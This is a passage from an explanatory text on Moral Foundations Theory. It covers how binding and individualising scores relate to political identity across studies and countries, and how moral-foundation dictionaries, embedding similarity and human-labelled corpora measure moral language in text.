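Averaging foundations into composites loses detail. Suppose a secular army officer scores 5 on Loyalty, 5 on Authority and 2 on Purity, and a nun scores 3, 4 and 5. Both have a binding score of 4.0, though only the nun is likely to object strongly to blasphemy. Subtracting one composite from the other also loses the overall level. Someone who scores 5 and 3 on the two composites gets the same +2 as someone who scores 2 and 0 and is nearly indifferent to everything on the questionnaire.

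To measure relative priorities, researchers sometimes "ipsatise" scores by subtracting a person's average from each of their scores, as PsyPost explains in its report on one such study. Anna's Care score becomes +2.0 and her Purity score −1.5. This removes the effect of any habit of rating everything highly, and it made the political differences in that study clearer. But a person's ipsatised scores always add up to zero, so someone who really cares more than most people about all five foundations looks average.

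### Correlations between the foundations

The grouping makes sense only if foundations correlate more strongly within groups than between them. They clearly do in a survey of 1,282 Norwegians that Enstad and Finseraas ran through a web panel in 2021. Andersen and Dichas (2026) report the correlations in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority |
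|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.61 | | | |
| Loyalty | 0.37 | 0.30 | | |
| Authority | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.67 | |
| Purity | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Foundations in the same group correlate at 0.61 to 0.67, and foundations in different groups at 0.08 to 0.37. The within-group correlations are close to the maximum expected given the questionnaire's random error. For Care and Fairness, with alphas of 0.62 and 0.64, that maximum is √(0.62 × 0.64), or 0.63. Loyalty and Authority correlate at 0.67, and their maximum is 0.69. A general habit of giving high ratings cannot explain much of the within-group correlations, because it would also raise the correlation between Fairness and Authority, which is almost zero.

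Five factors fitted Graham, Haidt and Nosek's data better than two, as with the MFQ, and better than three factors based on Shweder's ethics. The figures above might seem to favour fewer foundations, but both results can be true if the five are distinguishable and strongly correlated, as height and arm length are.

The two composites are also not opposite ends of one scale. Judging from the Norwegian figures, they correlate at about 0.32, so people who score high on one tend to score slightly higher on the other. *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* (2025) also reports a positive correlation, whereas the study of children's films found a weak negative one (−0.12) that could easily be due to chance. Strong attachment to the binding foundations is therefore a poor predictor of how much someone values Care.

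Binding scores also predict some judgements with no obvious political content. Niemi and colleagues gave 459 people unfinished sentences such as "Bob coerced Amy because..." and asked whether "he" or "she" should come next. When the verb described harm, people with higher binding scores more often chose the pronoun for the victim, as if something about the victim had caused the event. The result held in two further samples, of 249 and 788 people.

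### The 2009 questionnaire studies

Graham, Haidt and Nosek tested the link between moral foundations and politics in three questionnaire studies and a fourth that counted words in sermons. "Liberal" here has its American meaning, roughly "left-wing".

In the first study, 1,613 visitors to a research website rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their moral judgements. The researchers left topics such as gun rights out of the items so that people could not just recall their side's position. Liberals rated Care and Fairness as more relevant than conservatives did, and conservatives gave higher ratings to Loyalty, Authority and Purity. The pattern was similar among Americans, Britons and a mixed group from other countries.

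The second study also asked 2,212 Americans whether they agreed with moral statements, such as that a soldier should obey orders he disagrees with. It included a timed sorting task that measures how quickly people associate themselves with liberal or conservative politicians. The task gave the same pattern as people's own descriptions of their politics, so the result does not depend on how they understand the word "liberal".

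In the third study, 8,193 volunteers said how much money they would need to do unpleasant things in secret. The highest answer they could choose was "never for any amount". The acts included kicking a dog in the head (Care), throwing away ballots to help a candidate win (Fairness), renouncing their citizenship (Loyalty), slapping their father in a comedy sketch (Authority) and selling their soul in writing (Purity).

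The table gives the association between conservatism and each foundation in the second and third studies, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and education. A coefficient of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation more conservative scored, on average, half a standard deviation higher on the foundation. A negative coefficient means that liberals scored higher.

| Foundation | Relevance ratings | Moral statements | Refusal to act for money |
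|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.27 | −0.32 | 0.06 |
| Fairness | −0.36 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| Loyalty | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Authority | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

Conservatives scored higher on the binding foundations whichever method the researchers used. The liberal lead on Care and Fairness disappeared in the third study, where conservatives were very slightly more reluctant to violate these foundations for money. Graham, Haidt and Nosek suggest that conservatives scored higher on all five foundations in this study because they dislike trading away any moral rule. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

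The coefficient for Loyalty is 0.11 for relevance ratings and 0.67 for moral statements, perhaps partly because of how the statements are worded. One of the four Loyalty statements is that a government should sometimes put its own nation's well-being ahead of other nations', which is close to a political opinion. The four statements also have low internal consistency, with an alpha of 0.24.

Liberals and conservatives differed less starkly than popular accounts suggest. Haidt and Graham had written in 2007 that conservatives have many moral concerns that liberals do not recognise as moral at all. In the 2009 data, however, liberals on average gave the binding foundations some weight, though less than they gave Care and Fairness. Strong conservatives rated all five foundations about equally relevant, so they had not replaced Care and Fairness with the binding foundations.

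### Other samples and countries

All the participants in these studies chose to take part, many through YourMorals.org, a site that attracts people curious about their own morality. Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021) tested how much this self-selection matters in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, a meta-analysis of 89 samples that compared 33,804 independent participants with 192,870 from YourMorals.org. Liberals and conservatives differed in the expected directions in both sets, but the differences on the website appeared inflated, partly because its users were more interested in politics.

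Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, repeated the exercise with 46 studies, covering 96,851 people in 89 countries plus Hong Kong and Taiwan. The average correlations with conservative or right-wing identity, which Castilla-Estévez describes as quite similar to those of Kivikangas and colleagues, were:

| Foundation | Correlation | Share of differences explained |
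|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 2% |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 6% |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 8% |
| Authority | 0.39 | 15% |
| Purity | 0.36 | 13% |

Even for Authority, political identity explains only about 15 percent of the differences between people. The correlations also vary widely around their averages. The reported spread between samples implies that the true correlation for Authority would lie between 0.08 and 0.63 in 95 percent of comparable samples. For Care, the range is −0.41 to 0.12, so in some places the right probably values Care slightly more than the left does.

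Some of this variation is cultural. Kivikangas and colleagues found larger political differences in the United States and New Zealand than in European countries such as Sweden, Finland and Latvia. Castilla-Estévez found that politics was more closely linked to Fairness and Authority in countries with individualistic or egalitarian values, and less closely linked to Purity in more traditional ones. Culture made no clear difference to the links between politics and Care or Loyalty.

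The wording of the political question also affects which foundations show differences. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas explains that people outside the United States tend to connect "left" and "right" with economics, and "liberal" and "conservative" with social issues. Differences on Care and Fairness appear with the left-right labels, while differences on the binding foundations appear with the liberal-conservative labels. Kivikangas also reports that among Black and Hispanic people with little interest in politics, liberals and conservatives did not differ on any foundation.

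Facebook posts have supplied much of the data for predicting traits from text. *Murky Morality* (Bidwell, 2020), a master's thesis, analysed the MFQ answers of 1,261 Facebook users and found a broadly similar pattern. The political differences ran in the predicted directions, but the statistical models fitted too poorly to meet the standards Bidwell had set in advance.

### Hard cases

Loyalty often serves to protect individuals. A campaigner who says a country must never let its veterans sleep on the streets appeals to a national bond, but the purpose is to keep particular people warm and fed. Researchers who use composite scores have to count the appeal as binding, individualising or both, although the speaker may not distinguish between the two.

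Loyalty is also not exclusive to one political side. Talaifar and Swann (2019) cite John F. Kennedy, a Democratic president who called on Americans to serve their country, as evidence that liberals can hold binding values. They measured how "fused" people were with their country, or how deeply they felt at one with it. Conservatives scored higher than liberals on the binding foundations only among people with weak or moderate fusion. Strongly fused liberals endorsed these foundations too.

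Janoff-Bulman and Carnes (2013) go further and dispute that only conservatives have a morality centred on the group. They distinguish a morality of social order, in which members must conform and show solidarity, from one of social justice, in which the community is responsible for all its members. On this view, someone who supports high taxes to pay for public hospitals is thinking about the group, although the MFQ would probably count the attitude under Care or Fairness. Defenders of the original grouping can reply that the hospitals exist for individual patients. That is reasonable, but armies also exist to protect individuals, and support for an army can still express concern for the group.

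The MFQ rarely specifies which group a person should be loyal to, or who is suffering. Morris (2018) rewrote its items to mention either the respondent's own group or an outside group, and gave them to 153 people. Liberals showed particular concern for Care and Fairness when the items mentioned an outside group. A high binding score does not imply hostility to outsiders. According to *The Moral Ties That Bind . . . Even to Out-Groups* (2014), people who hold binding values and also see being moral as central to their identity tend to extend their concern beyond their own group.

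Purity is hard to classify as individualising or binding when people talk about health or the environment. "They are poisoning our river" may express fear for the children who swim in it (Care), disgust that something clean has been defiled (Purity), or both. Kivikangas suggests that a liberal could win over conservatives on environmental issues by stressing the purity of their ancestors' land, which ties Purity to a group. But a person who avoids food additives because they seem unnatural may not be thinking of any group.

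Health talk has some connection with binding values. In nine studies, Mooijman, Meindl and colleagues (2017) examined when people treat self-control as a moral matter, for example by seeing it as wrong to fail to lose weight or save money. People who did so tended to endorse the binding foundations, more than Care and Fairness. But the MFQ's Purity items concentrate on chastity, disgust and virtue, and may not capture a liberal's aversion to pesticides. Graham, Haidt and Nosek acknowledged that liberals may care more than conservatives about some kinds of purity and less about some kinds of fairness.

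*Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (2026) groups Proportionality, a kind of fairness, with the binding foundations. It does so because people's answers on Proportionality correlated with their answers on those foundations when Atari and colleagues developed the questionnaire. Proportionality still seems individualising, since it concerns what each person deserves.

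Classifying Proportionality as individualising or binding can change which of a person's two scores is higher. Suppose someone scores 4 on Care, 2 on Equality, 5 on Proportionality, 3 on Loyalty, 3 on Authority and 2 on Purity. If Proportionality is counted as binding, the individualising score is 3.0 and the binding score is 3.25. If it is counted as individualising, the scores are 3.67 and 2.67. Researchers should therefore check how each study treated Proportionality before comparing binding scores from the MFQ and the MFQ-2.

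### Whether foundations shape politics

Moral Foundations Theory suggests that moral intuitions come before political allegiance. A child who takes easily to rules and rituals would later find conservative arguments appealing. Alternatively, people may first pick a political side, perhaps their parents', and then learn which moral principles go with it. Graham, Haidt and Nosek left the question open in 2009, since a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first.

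By surveying the same people more than once, researchers can test whether someone's politics predicts later changes in their foundation scores, and whether their foundation scores predict later changes in their politics. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) used such data and concluded that politics shapes the foundations more than the foundations shape politics.

The main difficulty with this method is measurement error. Suppose that politics and Authority correlate at 0.5 and that nobody changes on either between two surveys. Suppose also that researchers measure politics perfectly but Authority with a reliability of only 0.7. Because the first Authority score is partly noise, politics helps to predict the second one, with a coefficient of about 0.15, while Authority adds nothing to the prediction of later politics. An analyst who ignored measurement error would conclude that politics drives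 Authority and not the other way round, although neither had changed. Haidt made a related objection to the earlier survey of Australian twins. A study of this kind can support either direction only after correcting for the difference in error.

People on opposite political sides differ less on the foundations when they have little interest in politics. This could be because they have not learned their side's principles, or because strong moral feelings make people interested in politics. The larger political differences on the 2009 moral statements hint that politics affects the answers directly, at least when an item resembles a policy.

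A third possibility is that something else shapes both people's politics and their morals. Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues (2020), in *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition*, linked the binding foundations to needs for certainty and safety, which earlier research had connected with conservatism. If they are right, an anxious person might adopt traditional politics and morals for the same reason. Their data are also correlational, so it remains uncertain which came first.

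Moral foundations and political identity probably influence each other. It seems hard to deny that politics affects people's answers, but the claim that foundations cause political identity still rests mostly on surveys taken at a single point in time.

### When a program detects party or religion instead

A program can predict binding scores without detecting any moral concern. Suppose it inferred everyone's political identity exactly from the politicians they mention and used nothing else. Given the correlations Castilla-Estévez reports, its R² would be about 0.15 for Authority, 0.13 for Purity and 0.08 for Loyalty, but only 0.02 for Care. A researcher might wrongly conclude that people reveal their binding values in language more readily than their compassion, even though the program had detected only their political identity.

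A model could use religion as a similar shortcut. *Religious Moral Righteousness Over Care*, a review and meta-analysis of 45 studies, found that religious people put more weight on Loyalty, Authority and Purity than on Care, especially if they were fundamentalists. Words such as "church" and "prayer" could therefore raise a predicted Purity score whatever the writer thinks about purity. Religion may also explain part of the political difference. In the 2009 study about money, which adjusted for attendance at religious services, the link between conservatism and Purity was only 0.11. The two earlier studies had no information on attendance.

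If politics shapes people's answers, then a binding score partly reflects their political side. A program that detects that side would be picking up part of what the score measures, but it would not have found a separate moral trait, and it would be of little use for telling apart two conservatives who attend the same church.

Researchers can check for this within groups, for example by seeing whether the program correctly ranks conservative churchgoers against one another. They can also measure how much the text adds to what they already know. For example, party and religion alone might give an R² of 0.20, and adding the text might raise it to 0.22. This second test can be too strict, because some people join a church because they care about purity, and adjusting for religion then removes part of the trait itself.

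A program that relies on party is also likely to fail in groups where party relates differently to the moral foundations. If its training data came mostly from politically engaged White Americans, it might give a Black Democrat a low binding score just because of her party.

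## Scoring moral language with dictionaries

The oldest way to detect moral foundations in text is to count words. A moral dictionary lists words that people tend to use when they express each foundation, such as "cruel" for Care or "obey" for Authority, and a program counts how often those words occur. Psychologists built the first one in the late 2000s to compare sermons, and researchers have since made larger ones. More accurate methods now exist, but dictionaries remain common, and many published findings about moral language rely on them.

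### How word counting works

The program splits a text into words and looks each one up in the dictionary. Whenever it finds a match, it adds one to the count for that word's foundation. Some entries are stems, so "nation*" also covers "national" and "nationalistic", and a few words count towards two foundations. Finally, the program divides each count by the length of the text, so that long texts don't score higher just for being long:

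score for a foundation = words that match the foundation / total words

An invented 12-word post reads, "Someone hurt that dog, and it was cruel not to protect it." In the first Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), "hurt", "cruel" and "protect" belong to Care, and no other word in the post matches. The post scores 3/12, or 0.25, on Care and 0 on the other foundations, which seems right.

Another post of 12 words reads, "I have an hour to kill before my pottery class starts today." The dictionary lists "kill" under Care and "class" under Authority, along with "caste" and "bourgeoisie". The post therefore scores 1/12, or 0.08, on each foundation, although it has no moral content.

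Dictionary scoring also ignores negation. "I refuse to obey an unjust law" has seven words, three of which ("refuse", "obey" and "law") belong to Authority and one ("unjust") to Fairness. It scores 0.43 on Authority and 0.14 on Fairness, although the writer is putting justice above obedience. The Authority score is reasonable as a measure of what the post is about, but not of what the writer supports. Many dictionaries keep separate lists for virtues and vices, but that doesn't help here, because "obey" still counts as a virtue word after "refuse to". Irony causes the same error. Someone who photographs a police car parked across a cycle lane and writes "Great respect for the law" gets a high score for Authority.

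Word counting also misses moral content that people express in ordinary words. The post about the man whose employer fired him by text message after twenty years contains no word from the first dictionary, so it scores 0 in every category.

### The sermon study

Graham, Haidt and Nosek made the first dictionary for the last of the four studies in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*. Graham and five research assistants collected as many words related to each foundation as they could from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. Graham and Haidt then deleted words that seemed too remote or whose main meaning was not moral. For example, they dropped "just" because it usually means "only". They settled on the remaining 295 words and stems before reading any of the sermons the study analyzed.

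They had first tried speeches from the Republican and Democratic conventions, but these contained too many policy proposals and appeals to the political centre. Preachers, by contrast, usually write their own sermons and address a community that shares their morals. The final collection had 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are very liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are very conservative.

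Raw counts gave the expected result for four foundations. Unitarians used more Care and Fairness words, and Baptists used more Authority and Purity words. But Unitarians also used more than twice as many Loyalty words, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

The researchers then checked how the preachers had used the words. They picked the 23 words and stems that differed most in frequency between the churches and extracted all 3,281 uses, each with two or three sentences of context. Four raters scored the passages without being told which church they came from. A passage scored 1 if it supported the foundation, −1 if it rejected the foundation and 0 if it was unclear or irrelevant.

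| Foundation | Unitarian, % of words | Baptist, % of words | Unitarian, average rating | Baptist, average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Fairness | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Loyalty | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Authority | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Reading the words in context reversed the Loyalty result. Unitarians often said "individual", which is on the Loyalty list as a word for breaking with the group, but they were praising individuality. Their uses of "group" mostly had nothing to do with loyalty. One Unitarian sermon added to the Authority count by urging people not to let any church or government authority dictate their beliefs.

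The ratings also have weaknesses. The Care ratings come from only two entries, "war" and "violen*". Most of the 78 Unitarian uses of "war" were about Iraq, while none of the 18 Baptist uses were. Baptists tended to mean a war between heaven and hell. The Care ratings therefore partly reflect what each church was preaching about during the Iraq war. The raters may also have guessed the church from a passage's wording.

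Haidt later gave a similar warning about speeches in Congress. On the website of The Righteous Mind, he notes that Democrats' recent uses of "authority" included a reference to a leading authority on Islamic culture, which should not count as respect for authority.

### Larger dictionaries

Papers give different sizes for the first dictionary. *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*, which compares English and Japanese tweets, reports that the 2009 article lists 295 entries, while the released version has 156 words and 168 stems, including some general moral terms. Writing out the words that the stems cover gives 591, the figure Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) use for their tests in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*.

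Its main successors are larger, and two of them also give each word a weight.

| Dictionary | How its makers chose the words | Size | Information about each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFD (2009) | Researchers' own lists, with help from thesauruses | 295 words and stems | Foundation, virtue or vice |
| MFD 2.0 (2019) | Researchers' lists, plus similar words suggested by software | 2,104 words | Foundation, virtue or vice |
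| MoralStrength (2019) | The first MFD, plus related words from WordNet, a database of word meanings | About 1,000 words | Strength of the virtue or vice, as rated by online workers |
| eMFD (2021) | Passages that online workers highlighted in news articles | 3,270 words | A probability and an average sentiment for each foundation |

Jeremy Frimer and colleagues, including Haidt and Graham, made MFD 2.0. They started with typical words for each foundation, used software to find words with similar meanings, and decided by hand which to keep. They then tested the new lists on short essays. According to *MoVa* (2025), a paper on classifying moral values, the essays came from more than 1,000 people in 58 countries. Provalis Research, a software company that distributes the dictionary, explains that the team measured how densely words from each list appeared in each essay. The new lists had higher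 average validity than the old ones. But essays written in answer to a researcher's questions probably contain more explicit moral vocabulary than posts about someone's day.

MoralStrength, by Oscar Araque, Lorenzo Gatti and Kyriaki Kalimeri, rates words by strength so that a program can tell a mild word from an extreme one. In a plain count, "murder" and "scratch" would contribute equally to Care if both were on the list. The ratings still don't account for how a word is used in a particular sentence.

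The extended dictionary, or eMFD, takes its weights from how readers respond to whole passages. Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, argue that a few experts thinking about isolated words are a poor guide to most people's moral intuitions. They recruited 854 Americans online, assigned each person one foundation per news article, and asked them to highlight the parts that reflected it. After discarding incomplete and hurried work, they calculated a weight for each word and foundation:

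weight = times annotators highlighted the word for the foundation / times annotators looking for that foundation saw the word

If annotators looking for Care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its Care weight would be 0.8. The actual Care weight of "suffer" is 0.32. A text's score is the average weight of the words that appear in the dictionary:

score for a foundation = sum of the matched words' weights for it / number of matched words

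Suppose a text contains "suffer" and two other listed words, with Care weights of 0.32, 0.10 and 0.06. Its Care score is the mean of those weights, 0.16. The score would be the same whether the text had ten words or a thousand, because the formula uses only the matched words. An eMFD score therefore indicates which foundations the matched words are associated with, but not how much of the text is moral. Researchers who compare eMFD scores with ordinary word counts are comparing different quantities.

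The highlighting also produces some odd entries, because annotators marked whole phrases and so gave weight to neutral words near a moral one. Nguyen and colleagues list "pocket" and "drivers" among the words with the highest Care weights, and "swamp" and "wing" among those with the highest Purity weights. "Swamp" probably ranks high because the articles date from November 2016 to January 2017, just after Donald Trump won an election in which he promised to "drain the swamp".

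Hopp and colleagues tested the eMFD on 1,985 articles that the annotators had not seen. Its scores separated the right-wing site Breitbart from the left-leaning *Huffington Post* more clearly than the older dictionaries did. It also better predicted how often people shared articles on Facebook, with an adjusted R² of 0.029, compared with 0.008 for the MFD and 0.007 for MFD 2.0. However, it still left 97 percent of the variation in sharing unexplained. Sharing is a weak test of a moral dictionary, because people share articles for many reasons besides morality.

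Newer dictionaries don't always do better. In *Moral Rhetoric in Politics*, Tütüncüler, Mutlu and Garibay (2021) compared the MFD, MFD 2.0 and eMFD on social media posts labelled by people and found that MFD 2.0 agreed best with the labels. They then used it to study Facebook posts by candidates for Congress. The eMFD was built from news articles, so it may suit some kinds of text better than others.

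A dictionary may also need changes before it works on a new topic. *Moral Expressions in 280 Characters or Less*, a study of British politicians' tweets after the 2016 Brexit referendum, found that the eMFD agreed with hand labels for only 66 percent of 300 tweets. The dictionary counted "lord" and "faith" towards Purity, but the politicians were talking about members of the House of Lords and having faith in people. Removing the two words prevented at least 170 errors. The study also added words about immigration, Islam and Turkey to the Purity list. This change is harder to defend, because a tweet welcoming immigrants would also count as Purity, and the score would partly measure the topic instead of the moral concern.

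### Closeness to seed words

Another approach does not require exact matches. Software can represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "cruel" and "vicious", get similar vectors.

To score a text, a researcher picks a few seed words for each foundation and averages their vectors. Nguyen and colleagues represented Care with "kindness", "compassion", "nurture", "empathy", "suffer", "cruel", "hurt" and "harm". Averaging the vectors of all the words in the text gives a second vector, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two:

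cos(d, f) = (d · f) / (|d| |f|)

Here d is the text's vector and f is the foundation's. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |d| and |f| are the vectors' lengths. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If a foundation's vector is (3, 4) and a text's is (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3, or 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A text with the vector (4, −3) would score 0.

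Because nearly every word has a vector, this method can score a post that contains no dictionary word. Hopp and colleagues recommend such methods for headlines and tweets, where a word count often finds no matches. However, the average includes every word, so neutral words can dilute the effect of a single moral one. Like simple word counts, the method also ignores word order. "The police protected the crowd from the thief" and "The thief protected the crowd from the police" get identical scores. The software that accompanies the eMFD partly addresses this with an option that analyses grammar to identify who did what to whom.

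Researchers disagree about whether vector similarity works better than counting words. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* cites earlier evidence that it does, and uses the method to find Facebook posts likely to have moral content. People then labeled posts drawn from the 5 percent closest to each foundation. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, however, vector similarity came last. The two studies used different seed words, since the Facebook study took whole lists from the first MFD, and they set different tasks. A method can be good enough to select posts for people to label and still be poor at classifying posts by itself.

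### Tests of the dictionaries against each other

Nguyen and colleagues examined the dictionaries before introducing their own classifier, Mformer, and found little overlap. The MFD and MFD 2.0 share 281 words, which is just under half of the MFD and about 14 percent of the MFD 2.0. Almost 90 percent of the words in the eMFD appear in neither. Two studies using different dictionaries could therefore report on "Loyalty" in the same texts while counting almost entirely different words.

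The lists also have accidental gaps. MFD 2.0 includes "deify" but not "deified", so a program that looks only for exact matches will miss the past tense. Users must also decide for themselves whether to count "bully" as a noun, a verb or both.

Nguyen and colleagues used the dictionaries to score 6,800 posts about family from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Longer posts contained more matched words, with a correlation of 0.59 for the MFD, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD. A correlation of 0.98 means that the eMFD finds matches at almost the same rate in every post, which suggests that many of its words are common. Dividing by length removed these strong correlations, but not the false matches. In one post of about 140 words, a woman's sibling says that she "refuses" help for her drug addiction, and MFD 2.0 marked the post as expressing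 Authority because of that word alone.

Some entries reflect stereotypes. MFD 2.0 lists "father" under Authority and "mother" under Care. Posts that mentioned a father scored higher on Authority, and those that mentioned a mother scored higher on Care. A researcher could easily mistake this for a discovery about how people see their parents. The first MFD put both words under Authority, so the result also depends on which edition the researcher uses.

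Nguyen and colleagues then compared each method with human labels on tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. Vector similarity had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.59, barely better than guessing. Word counts did somewhat better, and each newer dictionary tended to improve on the last. All fell well short of classifiers trained on labelled examples, which reached 0.76 to 0.85. On a separate collection of short moral rules, word counts were often only slightly better than chance. The eMFD had an advantage in the main test because the news sentences came from the same annotated articles that Hopp and colleagues had used to build it. Its lead over MFD 2.0 may be smaller than it looks, which would fit the result Tütüncüler and colleagues reported.

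These errors can change a study's conclusions. An earlier analysis of the Reddit forum had used MFD 2.0 and found that posts about family and marriage commonly expressed every foundation except Fairness. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated it with Mformer, only Loyalty stood out. They also repeated a study of tweets for and against various political causes and people, which had used the first MFD and found no link between moral foundations and people's stance on Donald Trump. With Mformer, they found links for Care, Loyalty and Authority. They suspect that the dictionary missed these links largely because most tweets are short and can easily express a foundation without containing any of its listed words. A disagreement between two methods doesn't show which is right, but Mformer had matched human labels much better.

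### Why researchers still use dictionaries

Dictionaries are no longer the best tool for labelling a text. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) describes their accuracy as very low but says they are still very popular because they take little computing power and are easy to interpret.

Dictionaries were still in use in 2026, including in research on language models. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) counts dictionary words in the reasons language models give for their answers to moral dilemmas. It divides each foundation's count by the total number of matched moral words, so reasons with three Care words and one Loyalty word would be 75 percent Care and 25 percent Loyalty. Purity words were so rare that the study dropped Purity and recalculated the shares for the other four foundations. This is reasonable for comparing those four, but the shares cannot show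 whether the models ignored purity or expressed it in words not on the list.

Other researchers use dictionaries as part of a larger method. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for patterns inside language models that correspond to each foundation, and checks them against the word lists in MFD 2.0. *Less Is Moral* (2026) trains its software partly on scores from a dictionary for Curry's rival theory of morality as cooperation. In *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, Malik, Youk and colleagues built that dictionary from crowd annotations.

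The best argument for dictionaries is that anyone can see why a text got its score. The error with "lord" in the Brexit tweets was easy to find and fix, and Graham, Haidt and Nosek could trace the misleading Loyalty result to particular words. It is much harder to find out why a large classifier gave a post 0.7 instead of 0.3.

Dictionaries are especially practical for very large collections because counting words needs no labelled examples or special hardware, even at that scale. In *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design*, Yuan and Chang (2025) applied the eMFD to the captions of more than three million TikTok and Instagram posts from the 2024 US presidential election.

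A fixed list also makes studies comparable. The same words give the same score in any laboratory and any year, whereas a company may change or withdraw the language model behind a newer method. *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* used the original MFD for comparability, since none of its successors had a tested Japanese counterpart. But scores are comparable only if researchers use the same dictionary, treat word endings in the same way and divide by the same total, and two studies that both report "MFD scores" may differ on these points.

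### Averages and single posts

Averaging over many texts reduces a measure's random errors but not its systematic ones. If a score is typically off by 8 percentage points, at random, from the true amount of moral language in a post, the average over n posts is typically off by 8/√n points, or 0.08 points for 10,000 posts. Counting "kill" as moral language when it means "pass the time" is a systematic error, but it cancels out when a researcher compares two groups that use the word this way equally often.

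Collecting more text makes a dictionary comparison more precise, but it does not remove an error that is more common in one group than in the other. The raw Loyalty comparison came out backwards even though the Unitarian sermons contained 177,629 words, because Unitarians used the listed words differently from Baptists.

Comparisons between topics are especially prone to error because each topic has its own vocabulary. Yuan and Chang found that posts about cryptocurrency had the highest positive Loyalty scores of any topic, and they suggest that owning it has become a sign of group identity. They may be right, but the score could also come from financial terms that have a moral meaning elsewhere. Reading a sample of the matched words in context would help to settle which explanation is correct. The captions also leave out what people said or showed in the videos, as Yuan and Chang acknowledge.

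Comparing groups by their average dictionary scores is therefore defensible when the groups write about similar things in similar ways and someone has checked the most influential words in context. For example, it would usually be defensible to compare one newspaper's coverage of an election in two successive months, but not to compare surgeons with soldiers, because "wound" and "order" are everyday words in their work.

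The score is usually too crude to mean much for a single post. Authority words made up 0.98 percent of the Baptist sermons and 0.46 percent of the Unitarian ones. If those words were scattered at random, about 89 percent of 12-word extracts from the Baptist sermons and about 95 percent of those from the Unitarian sermons would contain none. Finding one would still be weak evidence of which church an extract came from. If both churches were equally likely, it would raise the chance that the extract was Baptist from 50 percent to about 67 percent.

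Treating a dictionary score as a person's moral profile is even riskier. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) used MoralStrength to score 25 chief executives on the foundations, then gave the scores to language models that imitated the executives. But *MFTCXplain* (2025) notes that earlier research found an inconsistent link across foundations between people's use of dictionary words and their moral concerns.

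## Who decides which foundation a text expresses

Researchers train classifiers on human labels and judge both classifiers and dictionaries against them. But annotators often disagree about which foundation a text expresses, and a vote usually settles the disagreement.

### The instructions

In 2020, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues released 35,108 labelled tweets and the annotators' guide in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*. Ren and colleagues later analysed these tweets. Annotators label a tweet "non-moral" if it has no moral content. Otherwise, they choose the foundation that fits best and add any others that apply. Each foundation has one label for its virtue and one for its vice, because a demand to end suffering differs from a call for kindness. There are 11 labels in total, including "non-moral".

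The guide lists typical words for each label, such as "sacred" for the virtue of Purity and "chaos" for the vice of Authority, but warns against reading too literally. For example, someone who threatens to murder a dog for being too cute is not expressing a wish to harm it. The Weibo annotators' rule against weakly supported guesses about an author's intentions also comes from this guide.

Some tweets fit several labels. A tweet about praying for a sick friend could express Purity, Care or both. The guide allows both but advises restraint, since adding every conceivable label would make moral language look more common than it is. Hoover and colleagues had sometimes asked annotators to name a tweet's main foundation. Annotators agreed reasonably well on whether a foundation was present, but much less on which was the main one, so the guide recommends recording only presence or absence.

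The annotators attended repeated training sessions, and early on they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. Hoover and colleagues deliberately limited this, and the guide warns against "fabricating agreement". Correcting annotators until they all give the same answer improves the agreement statistics without making the tweets any clearer.

### Tweets, annotators and votes in the Twitter corpus

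The tweets cover seven topics: Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray in police custody, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo, and hate speech and offensive language. A random sample of tweets on these topics would have contained too few moral ones, so the researchers scored tweets by their closeness to seed words. For each topic, they took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each virtue and vice. They added 500 more with scores near zero. The corpus therefore contains a higher proportion of moral language than Twitter did, and it probably underrepresents tweets that make a moral point in unusual words.

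The mix of labels depends heavily on the topic. About 90 percent of the hate-speech tweets were labeled non-moral, compared with 19 percent of those about Hurricane Sandy. The vice of Purity appears in 19 percent of the #MeToo tweets and 2 percent of the hate-speech tweets.

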